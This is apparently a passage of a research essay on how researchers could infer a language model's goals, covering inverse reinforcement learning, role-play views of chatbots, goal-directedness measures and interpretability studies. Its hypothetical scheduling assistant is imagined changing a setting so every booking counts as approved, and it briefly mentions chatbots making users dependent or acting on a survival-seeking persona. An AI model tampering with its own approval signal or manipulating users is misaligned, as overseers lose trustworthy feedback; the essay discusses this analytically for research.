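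The ambiguity becomes serious when the environment changes. Suppose pressing a button leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, and an agent always presses it. The agent might value each room at 1, or it might value the first at 10 and the second at −8. Both average 1, so the agent would make the same choices either way. Then someone repairs the button so that it always leads to the second room. With the first set of values, the agent would still expect to gain 1 by pressing it, but with the second set it would expect to lose 8.

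Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen very generally. If the results of an action change, then for any average value we choose, some reward that fits the agent's old behaviour gives the action that value in the new environment. The proof requires that the reward can depend on the state the agent reaches, as it does in the button example. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to predict what a model will do in new circumstances by learning its goal.

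A defender of inferring the goal from the learned function could reasonably reply that knowing the whole function, as we supposed the researchers do, is like watching an agent in a great many environments. A language model's input can often describe a change in its circumstances. For example, the function includes the model's response when a user says that the button now always leads to the second room.

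### How far varied environments help

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an experimenter who can change an agent's environment. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a place x. The path may run through another place, y, so we can't tell whether the agent also values y. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is no more than 4, it must value y, and we also learn something about how much it values y compared with x.

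If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, a few experiments are enough to estimate how much the agent values each place. The experimenter first finds the places the agent likes most and least by repeatedly making it choose between pairs of places. At every other place, the agent then chooses between staying and taking a gamble that leads to either the best place or the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the worst place is 30 per cent, the value of its current place is 70 per cent of the way from worst to best. Each experiment can test many places at once and halves the remaining uncertainty. For 1,000 places and a precision of one part in a thousand, about 30 experiments would be enough.

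Some uncertainty remains even then, but most of it is harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what the agent does in any environment. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars. No experiment can rule out the possibility that the agent has no preferences and merely happens to behave this way, but we can set that possibility aside as before.

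Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic for an experimenter to have complete control over an agent's environment, so they also tested one who could only build walls in a simulated 10-by-10 maze. One place had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of their many estimates of these rewards was wrong by more than 5 for at least one place. They found that choosing a series of mazes to rule out as many possible reward functions as they could was an effective way to identify the true one.

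Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a similar conclusion about agents that choose partly at random. They assume the agent earns a bonus for varying its actions, so it usually takes the better action but sometimes a worse one. (The optimum of post-training with a penalty for leaving a reference model has a similar mathematical form.) Knowing the probability of each action narrows down the reward function more than knowing only the best action, but still does not determine it. With 100 states and 4 actions in each, the reward function consists of 400 numbers. The four probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, which leaves 100 undetermined. These correspond to how much the agent values its future from each state. Cao and colleagues note that many existing methods tacitly fill this gap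 by assuming that the agent is short-sighted.

If we observe agents with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, we can usually determine the reward up to an added constant. If the two cases are too similar, small errors in the estimated probabilities can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition for when such observations are enough to determine the reward. It also shows that observations that aren't enough may still let us train an agent that acts optimally in a new environment.

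These results answer much of the original objection. An observer who sees an agent act in enough different environments, and who knows how it turns its preferences into actions, can learn nearly everything about those preferences that matters for prediction. But the second condition is hard to meet. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour may not include the true one. In the corridor, an impatient agent with reward B stops in the middle. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would expect an agent with reward B to go to the end, and would therefore wrongly reject B, no matter how many times they saw the agent stop in the middle.

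### Separating goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can learn if we don't know how rational an agent is. They are interested in inferring what people want, but their argument applies to any system. They divide behaviour into a reward R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy:

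p(R) = π

The planner includes all the agent's skills, biases and errors. But for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

We can describe a chess program that always wins as wanting to win and choosing the best moves, or as wanting to lose and choosing the worst moves for that purpose. Both descriptions predict the same move in every position, so we couldn't decide between them by watching more games. Varied environments helped Amin and Singh's experimenter only because the experimenter already knew that the agent was good at getting what it wanted.

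The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always follows this policy.
- The agent wants, at each moment, to do exactly what it does, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
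- The agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation of the policy has to produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy's shortest description. Each of the absurd explanations consists of that description and a few extra lines. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few extra symbols, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether the chess program's goal is to win or to lose. The proof assumes a programming language in which these steps are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

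Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation of human behaviour would be more complicated than the absurd ones, because it would have to describe every human bias in detail. For instance, thinking about an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this argument as a conjecture, and it may not apply to every machine. The shortest description of a chess program's moves may well be the one its designers had in mind, a search combined with a formula for scoring positions. The sensible explanation would then be about as simple as the absurd ones, and simplicity still wouldn't be a reason to choose one over another. Nobody knows whether a large language model is more like the chess program or a person in this respect.

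If we define a goal as something a system steers towards, an outcome the system reliably avoids can't be its goal, which excludes the chess program that wants to lose. This rule is sensible, but we didn't learn it from the program's moves. Armstrong and Mindermann call such rules normative assumptions. They think people must share many of them, because we often agree about what other people want and when they are being irrational. We have less reason to trust these assumptions for a neural network, whose mistakes can be very unlike ours.

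The rule also leaves less extreme cases open. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin may have wanted to move right and been good at it, or it may have wanted coins and been unable to recognise one that wasn't beside a wall. Langosco and colleagues preferred the first explanation, but both fit every move the agent made. The difference would matter if developers continued training it. If training it only to recognise coins better made it collect them, that would suggest it had wanted them all along. Developers change their models often, so they would have reason to care about goals even if they knew exactly what the current version would do.

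### The predictor and its characters

A language model may not fit our earlier assumption that there is one agent whose goal we want to know. Suppose a user asks a pretrained model to continue a story in which a detective questions a thief. The model writes a clever question for the detective and a clever lie for the thief. The two characters seem to pursue conflicting goals. The same function produced both characters, so it would be odd to take either goal as the model's own.

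In a 2022 essay called *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus compared a model like this to the laws of physics, which govern animals that want food but have no goals of their own. Janus argued that a system trained to predict text can similarly simulate agents with all kinds of objectives. On this view, we should ascribe goals to the simulated agents and not to the system.

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues make the related proposal that we think of a chatbot as playing a part. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game chooses an object at the start and answers questions about it, but a chatbot may not have settled on any object. If the user regenerates the chatbot's final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies. It is playing the part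 of someone who has an object in mind, and it could play the part of someone with a goal in the same way. The researchers don't find this entirely reassuring, because a chatbot that can send emails or spend money could do real harm while playing a character who wants to survive.

Other writers deny that language models have goals at all. On the view that Lederman and Mahowald call bibliotechnism, models are a "cultural technology" like a library or a printing press, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Unlike libraries, models produce new text, but Lederman and Mahowald reply on behalf of the view that even new sentences can inherit their meaning from the human writing in the training data. They find invented names harder for this view to explain. A model can name something it has just made up, and the name can't inherit its reference from human writing that never used it for that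 thing. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this would be easy to explain if language models had intentions, and that an interpretationist can accept that they do.

This counts against the comparison with a library, but it doesn't show whose intention it is. If a model writes a story in which an explorer names a new island, the intention to name it could belong to the explorer rather than the model. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an argument with a similar gap, in which the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever conclude that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. A character in a story can do both, so these abilities don't show whether the beliefs and desires belong to the model or to a character.

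The experiments with insecure code seem to favour the view that goals belong to characters. Dubiński and colleagues turned a model's harmless answers malicious by rewording the questions, without changing its weights. This is easier to explain if the wording affects which character the model produces than if the weights contain a single goal, although a single goal of misbehaving only in certain circumstances would also fit the results.

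The distinction between the assistant's goals and the model's matters less in practice after post-training, because developers train the model to produce one character, the assistant, in almost every conversation. If the assistant reliably steers towards some outcome and controls tools that can bring it about, the outcome will occur whether we ascribe the goal to the assistant or to the model. The distinction matters when something changes the character, such as a strange prompt or further training, because a goal that belongs only to the assistant could then disappear, while one that belongs to the model should remain.

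This suggests a way to look for goals of the model itself. Suppose a model steered its conversations to make users rely on it more. If it did this only when playing the assistant, the assistant character would be enough to explain the behaviour. If it also did this when playing detectives, thieves and historical figures whose own goals gave them no reason to, the model would be a better explanation than any of its characters. Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence on such stable dispositions inconclusive, and they also mention that there may be no definite answer to whether our existing concepts apply to such systems.

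## What a computational-level description of a model's goals must contain

*Surprisal is Not a Theory* divides Marr's standard for a computational-level theory into three parts: the goal of the computation, why that goal is appropriate for the system, and the logic of the strategy for carrying it out. The paper applies this standard to psychologists who use language models' word probabilities to explain how people read. The standard also suits claims about a model's goals. Someone who says only that a model wants approval has given at most the first part.

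A description of a model's goals also has to make up for what training leaves open. The training objective doesn't determine what the network does with unfamiliar inputs, and even a complete record of what it does may fit several goals. Together with Marr's standard, these gaps give six requirements. Researchers who describe a model's goals should:

1. name the system that has the goals, which could be the bare weights, a persona or an agent with tools
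2. state the inputs for which the description holds, including some that training did not cover
3. rank outcomes, and not merely list outputs
4. separate the goals from the system's beliefs and abilities
5. explain why the behaviour suits these goals in this environment, and exclude rival goals
6. state where the description fails

### A scheduling assistant with three possible goals

Imagine a company trains a language model to arrange meetings. An employee asks for a meeting, and the model reads everyone's calendars and recent emails, then books a time. The employee clicks "approve" or "disapprove", and training rewards approval. All the training requests come from one office, where people like to meet soon and mark any time that doesn't suit them as busy. The first slot that is free in every calendar therefore suits everyone, and the employee approves when the model books it.

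After training, the assistant's goal might be to arrange meetings that suit people, to get approval, or to fill the first free slot. The table shows how we would expect the assistant to behave in four situations under each goal.

| Situation | Goal: meetings that suit people | Goal: approval | Goal: first free slot | Met in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary request from the training office | Books the first free slot | Books the first free slot | Books the first free slot | Yes, so training could not separate the goals |
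| The first free slot is 3 a.m. for a colleague abroad, and the employee knows this | Books a later slot | Books a later slot | Books 3 a.m. | No |
| The first free slot clashes with a colleague's school run, which she has mentioned only in an email the employee hasn't seen | Books a later slot | Books the first free slot | Books the first free slot | No |
| The assistant could change a setting so that every booking counts as approved | Leaves the setting alone | Changes the setting | Leaves the setting alone | No |

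The colleague abroad and the school run are enough to tell these three goals apart. For example, an assistant that moves the meeting for the colleague abroad but not for the one with the school run fits only the goal of approval. But this conclusion assumes that we are looking at the right system, that it understood both situations and that these three goals are the only candidates.

### Which system, and for which inputs

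Suppose the model suggests three times that suit everyone, and a separate booking program always takes the earliest. Someone who saw only the bookings might think the model prefers early meetings, although the preference comes from the program. Researchers can find the source of a preference by changing one part at a time. If they make the program choose at random among the model's suggestions and the early bookings stop, the preference wasn't the model's. They can also vary the persona to find out whether a preference belongs only to the assistant.

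In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a smaller system than any of these. He argues that we talk to a "virtual entity" tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. He ascribes "quasi-desires" to this entity, a term that leaves open whether they are real desires.

The choice of system affects what counts as evidence. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) mentions one reason to doubt that language models have beliefs and desires: a model may respond inconsistently to different users or prompts. This would count against a single goal in the weights. But on Chalmers's view, the inconsistent responses come from different entities, which can naturally want different things.

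The description must also state which inputs it covers. All three goals fit the assistant's behaviour on the training requests, so a description that covers only those requests can't help us choose between them. But nobody could check a description that claims to cover every possible input. The researchers might reasonably claim that the assistant tries to suit people whenever a request is in English, involves no more than 20 people in any time zones and contains no attempt to deceive it. Training covered only one office, so the part about time zones is a real prediction. Someone else should then draw new requests from this range and compare the assistant's bookings with the researchers' predictions.

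### Outcomes, beliefs and abilities

"Books Tuesday at ten" is an output, and we couldn't predict from a list of a million such outputs what the assistant will do with the next request. With a ranking of outcomes, we can work out which available slot leads to the best outcome. "Meetings that suit people" isn't yet a full ranking. If no slot this month suits all six people, the phrase doesn't determine whether the assistant should book one that suits five or wait until next month. To test a ranking, researchers can remove the assistant's first choice and see whether it moves to the outcome they ranked second. If the results of a booking are uncertain, researchers also need to know how much better one outcome is than another.

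Even a correct ranking can't be used to predict the assistant's behavior without an account of what it knows and can do. Suppose it books the meeting at a time that is 3 a.m. for the colleague abroad. Its goal may be to fill the first free slot. Or it may be trying to suit her but not know that she is abroad, or know this but be bad at converting time zones. The researchers can tell it where she is, without changing anything else, and then give it a reliable converter. If it moves the meeting after either change, it wasn't simply filling the first free slot.

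*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this separation is harder for language models than for animals. We can usually infer any one of beliefs, desires and actions from the other two. We can be fairly sure of a dog's desires, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, so we can infer from its actions what it believes about some unattended food. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its beliefs and its desires, so we can't infer much about either from its actions alone.

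The paper adds that, in a pure conversation, there is no clear difference between a model's actions and its statements. The scheduling assistant is easier to study because booking a meeting is an action. Its statements are much weaker evidence of its goals, because if employees like to read "I chose this time because it suits everyone", training would reward that sentence whichever of the three goals the assistant had.

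### Reasons, rivals and failures

In the training office, people mark unsuitable times as busy, so booking the first free slot is a good way to arrange suitable meetings. This is the "why" of the assistant's behaviour, and it depends on how people in that office use their calendars. In another office, people might leave their calendars blank, and the first free slot would often be a bad time. An assistant that wanted to suit people would then have a reason to search their emails or ask them. To predict this, we need to understand how booking the first free slot serves the goal, not just that the assistant's past bookings are consistent with it.

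*Surprisal is Not a Theory* gives an example of how little a good fit can explain. Over 120 papers cite Natural Stories, a dataset of how long people take to read each word of a text. Researchers had used it to show that people take longer to read words to which language models assign low probability. The original release turned out to have shifted the reading times by one word. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* objects to the advice that researchers should simply rerun their analyses, and asks why the analyses had succeeded when the reading times were matched to the wrong words. There may be a harmless explanation, since a difficult word could slow people down on the next one, but the researchers had not needed it to get a good fit.

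Marr could argue that addition is the only operation that lets a cash register bill fairly. Researchers can't expect a proof like this for a trained model, so they have to list the rival goals they can think of and give the observation that rules out each one. The list may leave some out. If people complain about bad meeting times, for example, an assistant that wants to avoid complaints would behave in all four situations just like one that wants meetings to suit people. To tell these goals apart, researchers would have to test the assistant with a colleague who never complains, and make sure it knows that she doesn't.

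Finally, the description must state where the model fails to do what it should. Bechtel and Shagrir point out that Marr wanted to characterise the function a system actually computes, even if in idealised form, whereas researchers who build Bayesian models of thinking characterise the function it should compute and assume that the real system comes close. That assumption is risky when describing goals, because the exceptions may be what matters most to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

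Suppose the scheduling assistant overlooks someone's needs in a tenth of meetings with more than 15 people, and ignores everyone else's needs whenever an email appears to come from the chief executive. In the large meetings it is still trying to suit everyone but failing, so a better tool for comparing calendars should help. The tool wouldn't help with those emails, because the assistant is pursuing a different goal when it responds to them. A good description would include both failures and how often they occur. The researchers should write down the description, the system and the range of inputs before testing, so that they can't add an exception after every wrong prediction.

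### Whether the goal must be something inside the model

Researchers can meet all six requirements without finding anything in particular inside the model. Philosophers disagree about whether these six are enough. Some would add a seventh, that the goal correspond to something in the model that researchers could alter to change the behaviour in the way one would predict from the goal.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in explaining what a system does by treating it as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict its behaviour. He called this taking the intentional stance towards the system. Interpretationists, whose view Lederman and Mahowald trace partly to Dennett, add that such a system really has those beliefs and desires.

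On this view, ascribing a goal succeeds if it explains and predicts well. Suppose that the goal of suiting people correctly predicts 95 of 100 new bookings, the goal of filling the first free slot predicts 60, and no equally simple rule without goals does as well as the first. Then the assistant has the goal of suiting people, and there is no further fact to look for inside it. *Can AI systems have free will?* draws a more cautious conclusion from Dennett's criterion: if ascribing agency to AI systems is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining them, this is "at least good evidence" that they really are agents. Evidence can be outweighed, so on this version examining the network might still change our minds.

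Representational accounts, associated particularly with Jerry Fodor, require more. On these accounts, wanting something means having an internal representation of it that plays the right part in producing actions. Researchers who accept this would look for a state inside the assistant that represents how well a time suits a colleague, and then suppress it. The assistant should then stop avoiding the school run but still be able to say when the colleague collects her children. If it can't, the researchers may have removed a belief and left the goal alone.

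We can't tell from the learned function whether a scheduling assistant represents how well a slot suits a person, because two assistants could make the same booking for every request and still differ at Marr's algorithmic level. If one estimated how well each slot suits each person and the other followed thousands of separate rules, only the first would contain a state that represents suitability.

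Real language models can differ in a similar way. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* compared two small ones, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences that people had completed with a word of their own. The two models' final probabilities for these words were very similar, with a correlation of 0.92. But when the researchers read predictions from each layer, the probabilities changed sharply at the last layer in GPT-2 and rose gradually in Pythia. The paper concludes that such models are not interchangeable as theories of reading, which seems too strict as a point about the computational level. But if a goal has to be an internal representation, such differences could determine whether a system has one.

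The seventh requirement is easiest to test when the goal is in readable text. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) says it is "hard to resist the conclusion" that language agents have beliefs and desires in Fodor's sense. These agents are programs that use a language model together with stored sentences about what the agent believes and plans. The paper also concludes that many other accounts allow this, although philosophers who expect a mind to be organised internally like a human one may disagree. If the scheduling assistant kept a note that read "Find times that suit everyone", researchers could replace "everyone" with "the director" and watch the bookings. If the bookings didn't change, the note would have no influence on them, so it would not be the assistant's goal on a representational account.

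The seventh requirement does little to help someone predict how an unchanged assistant will behave within the stated range of inputs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that several ascriptions of beliefs and goals may make identical predictions in all the situations we care about, and that there may be no "ground truth" about which is correct. Dennett's followers can accept such ties, because nothing they want to predict depends on them. But if the company trains the assistant further, two goal ascriptions that used to make the same predictions may start to make different ones. Knowing what is inside the assistant could then help, so it seems best to treat the seventh requirement as an extra claim that researchers can make and test, rather than a condition for having a description at all.

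### Agents as systems that would adapt

Two groups of researchers have turned Dennett's idea into formal definitions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

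Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it goes where it intended only 75 per cent of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The chances of getting the cheese are:

- Choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- Choosing left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

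The mouse should therefore choose right. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left. This adaptation shows that the mouse chooses in order to bring about some outcome.

The mouse adapts both to changes in the ice, which affect where it ends up, and to changes in the cheese's position. Kenton and colleagues test whether the mouse values where it ends up for its own sake by stopping its position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position was only a means to the cheese. They also check that the mouse stops adapting when its choice has no effects at all, in case its behaviour changes for some unrelated reason.

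The same procedure could distinguish between two of the scheduling assistant's candidate goals. The company counts every booking as approved and tells the assistant so, then tells it that everyone has started to dislike mornings. If the assistant moves meetings to the afternoon, it values suitable meetings for their own sake. If it no longer adapts to what people like, it valued suitable meetings only as a means to approval.

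Kenton and colleagues prove that their method gives the correct answer under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose what is best for them. An assistant might have the goal but fail to adapt because it misunderstood the announcement. The result also depends on which variables the researchers include. If they left out approval, the method would label whatever directly causes approval as the assistant's goal, even though it might only be a means to approval.

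Most systems trained by reinforcement learning would change their behaviour only after more training in the new environment. Under their definition, Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the finished policy. A thermostat is also not an agent by itself, but a thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently for a different heater. A language model such as the scheduling assistant may be an exception, because we can explain a change to it in words. Kenton and colleagues say that humans pass their test easily partly for this reason.

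### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' method gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a quantity called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

A goal doesn't determine how well a system pursues it, so the researchers consider every level of competence. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, in order to assume as little as possible. For a single decision, this behaviour has the form

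π_β(d | s) ∝ exp( β · U(d, s) )

where U(d, s) is the expected value, according to the goal, of taking action d in situation s. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the system acts at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. If there are n possible actions, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[ log π_β(d | s) ] − log(1/n)

where E is the average over what the system really does. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best choice of β also gives 80 per cent, and the average logarithm is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random gives log ½, or −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible with two actions.

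Suppose the scheduling assistant always chooses between two slots and takes the more suitable one 80 per cent of the time. If the more suitable slot is always the earlier one, as in training, the goals of suitable meetings and early meetings both score 0.19. If it is the earlier one in only half of the requests, suitability still scores 0.19, but the goal of early meetings scores zero because the assistant takes the earlier slot exactly half the time. The measure can therefore distinguish the goals only if the researchers include requests where the two conflict.

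The measure can't always distinguish a goal from a means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect one thing only through another, the system will score at least as high for goal-directedness towards the second as towards the first. If the assistant could get approval only by arranging suitable meetings, it would score at least as high for suitability as for approval, even if approval was all it wanted. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to break the link between them, as Kenton and colleagues do. The measure also gives the same score for reliably avoiding an outcome as for reliably pursuing it, although MacDermott and colleagues explain how to add a minus sign for avoidance.

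A high score is strong evidence of a goal, but a low score doesn't show that a system has none. MacDermott and colleagues calculated scores for an agent that always behaved in the best possible way in a grid of 40 squares. When they rewarded it for reaching one particular square, it scored 37.8 for that goal, but it scored only 18.9 when they rewarded it for reaching any of four squares. The agent was just as competent, but the second goal was easier, and more ways of behaving would have achieved it. The agent still headed for the nearest squares, so a search over many possible goals still found one with a high score.

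MacDermott and colleagues warn that the choice of variables matters here too. Any system that acts predictably gets the highest possible score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs, so they think it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. For the scheduling assistant, researchers should ask how well its bookings serve people or win approval, not how well they match a list of those same bookings.

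Their measure also applies only to the situations in which the researchers observe the system. They suggest that measuring behaviour after deliberate changes to the environment might separate true goals from those that merely correlated with them, but leave this for later work. They also expect examining a network's internal workings to help. If researchers could reconstruct the algorithm a network had learned, they might discover which outcomes it was directed towards without having to think of those outcomes first.

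## How far existing methods supply such a description

Researchers have reconstructed the algorithms of some neural networks in great detail and have found plans inside others. They have also searched language models for hidden objectives and tried to infer models' preferences from their choices. This work is relevant to what a model computes or pursues, but we can learn the least about goals from the networks we understand best.

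### Recovered algorithms without goals

The standard example is addition on a clock. Nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add like this on a "clock" with 113 hours. They found that the network places each number on several circles and combines the positions with trigonometric identities such as

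cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270 degrees from the top and 5 is at 150 degrees. The angles add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, and 2 is at 60 degrees. To check their account, the researchers deleted parts of the network's activity. The network failed when they deleted the parts the account relied on, but not when they deleted the other parts.

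Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that compute the same function with a different algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two positions instead of adding the angles. For 9 and 5, the midpoint lies in the direction of 210 degrees. For 11 and 3, which also make 2, it lies opposite, at 30 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so a network can determine the sum from that line. Changes to the architecture made one algorithm or the other more likely.

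The explanation of the network that adds numbers modulo 113 is about as good as any explanation of a neural network. There are only 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, so researchers can check all of them and state exactly what the network computes. They can also describe two algorithms for computing it, as Marr did for the Fourier transform. But the network only adds numbers, without steering towards an outcome.

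In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic later studied how a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. If the lines are 60 characters wide and the current line already has 55, an eight-letter word won't fit, so the next token should be a line break. The model has to compute this from tokens, which vary in length.

The researchers found that the model keeps a count of the characters in the current line, which it represents as a position along a curve in its internal activity. It compares this count with the width of the earlier lines to get the space left, then compares that space with the length of the next word. The researchers used this account to find strings of characters that disrupted the count.

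This finding supplies both halves of a computational-level description for one small part of a language model. The model computes whether the next word fits on the line, which suits its task because people wrap text at a fixed width. The training objective helps explain why the computation suits the task, since predicting wrapped text requires predicting the line breaks. However, nobody could have learned from the objective that the model counts characters. The finding also gives no reason to think that the model would act to make lines shorter.

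### Several explanations of one network

Zhong and colleagues found different algorithms in different networks, and examining each network can show which algorithm it uses. The problem is more troubling if several algorithms fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example is "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program could compute this by checking whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then answering 1 if only the first check succeeds. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then answer 1 if either check succeeds. Both methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

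The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and tried two common ways of explaining it. One started from the network and looked for circuits, which are subsets of the neurons and connections that compute XOR on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits. The neurons of each circuit could be read as logical steps in an average of 535.8 consistent ways, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

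In the other search, researchers started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. To test a match, they set the neurons to the values those neurons would have if a step had come out differently, then checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, under a total of 159 different assignments of steps to neurons.

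The problem grew with network size. When the researchers increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

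*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) raises a further problem for tests that match algorithms to neurons. If researchers may use any rule, however complicated, to translate the network's activity into the steps of an algorithm, the match can come from the rule rather than the network. Such rules reached over 80 per cent on the standard measure of a match even in untrained networks with random weights. With enough freedom, someone could probably "find" a representation of what suits people inside any scheduling assistant. A match is evidence of what the network represents only if the researchers limit the allowed rules in advance.

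One reply that Méloux and colleagues consider is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which give identical predictions even though they seem to describe different underlying things. Another reply is to choose the explanation with the fewest parts, but they doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. They have more hope for combining several kinds of evidence and for stricter tests, in which an explanation must account for every part of the network except those shown to make no difference.

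They also accept that their networks are toy models and that large language models might be different, but they think someone would have to show why larger models would not have the problem.

The reply about prediction works well for XOR, because there are only four combinations of inputs and all the explanations make the same predictions for them. It is weaker for a language model, where two explanations could make the same predictions for every input anyone has tested and different ones for the next. Rival explanations of a model's mechanism still don't prevent researchers from describing its goals, as long as they look for and test inputs or changes to the network for which the explanations make different predictions.

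### Plans in a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. A good player has to plan, because a careless move can make the level impossible long before the player runs into trouble.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban well although its designers gave it no planning procedure and no explicit model of what its moves would do. They guessed that if the network planned, it would represent two facts about each square: the direction, if any, from which the player would next enter it, and the direction, if any, in which a box would next leave it.

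To test this, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the network's activity at one square and predict one of these facts. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activity than when given only the picture of the board. When drawn as arrows, their predictions mostly form routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the routes became more accurate, and in some levels the network switched from an obvious but blocked route to a longer one that was open.

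The researchers then changed the plans. They built 200 levels with a short path and a long one. To the network's activity, they added numbers that represented the player never taking the short path and directed it towards the long one. At the last layer, this made the player take the long path and still solve the level 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent when they added random numbers of a similar size. In another 200 levels, they used the same method to redirect a box and succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent for random numbers. Redirecting a box worked less well at the first layer, where they succeeded 56.2 per cent of the time, compared with 31.5 per cent for random numbers.

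An earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), found that such a network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network also sometimes moves in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. Someone who saw only the moves might think the circling was a mistake or a pointless habit.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then worked out part of the planning algorithm in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network's memory contains 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and 59 of them store routes. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the proportion of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still reduced the proportion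 by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

The network builds its routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles put negative numbers into the route channels, and these spread back along a blocked route and remove its last few steps. Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to improve the network, which had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares. After they made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, it solved a level of 40 by 40. The account is incomplete, since they couldn't interpret 21 of the channels, but they found similar structures in four other networks they had trained separately.

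These studies go well beyond the work on clock arithmetic because they find a state inside the network that corresponds to a future course of action, and changing that state changes the action in the expected way. They also help to separate abilities from goals. If a player fails a level but solves it when given more time to plan, the failure came from too little planning time rather than from a goal that didn't involve the boxes.

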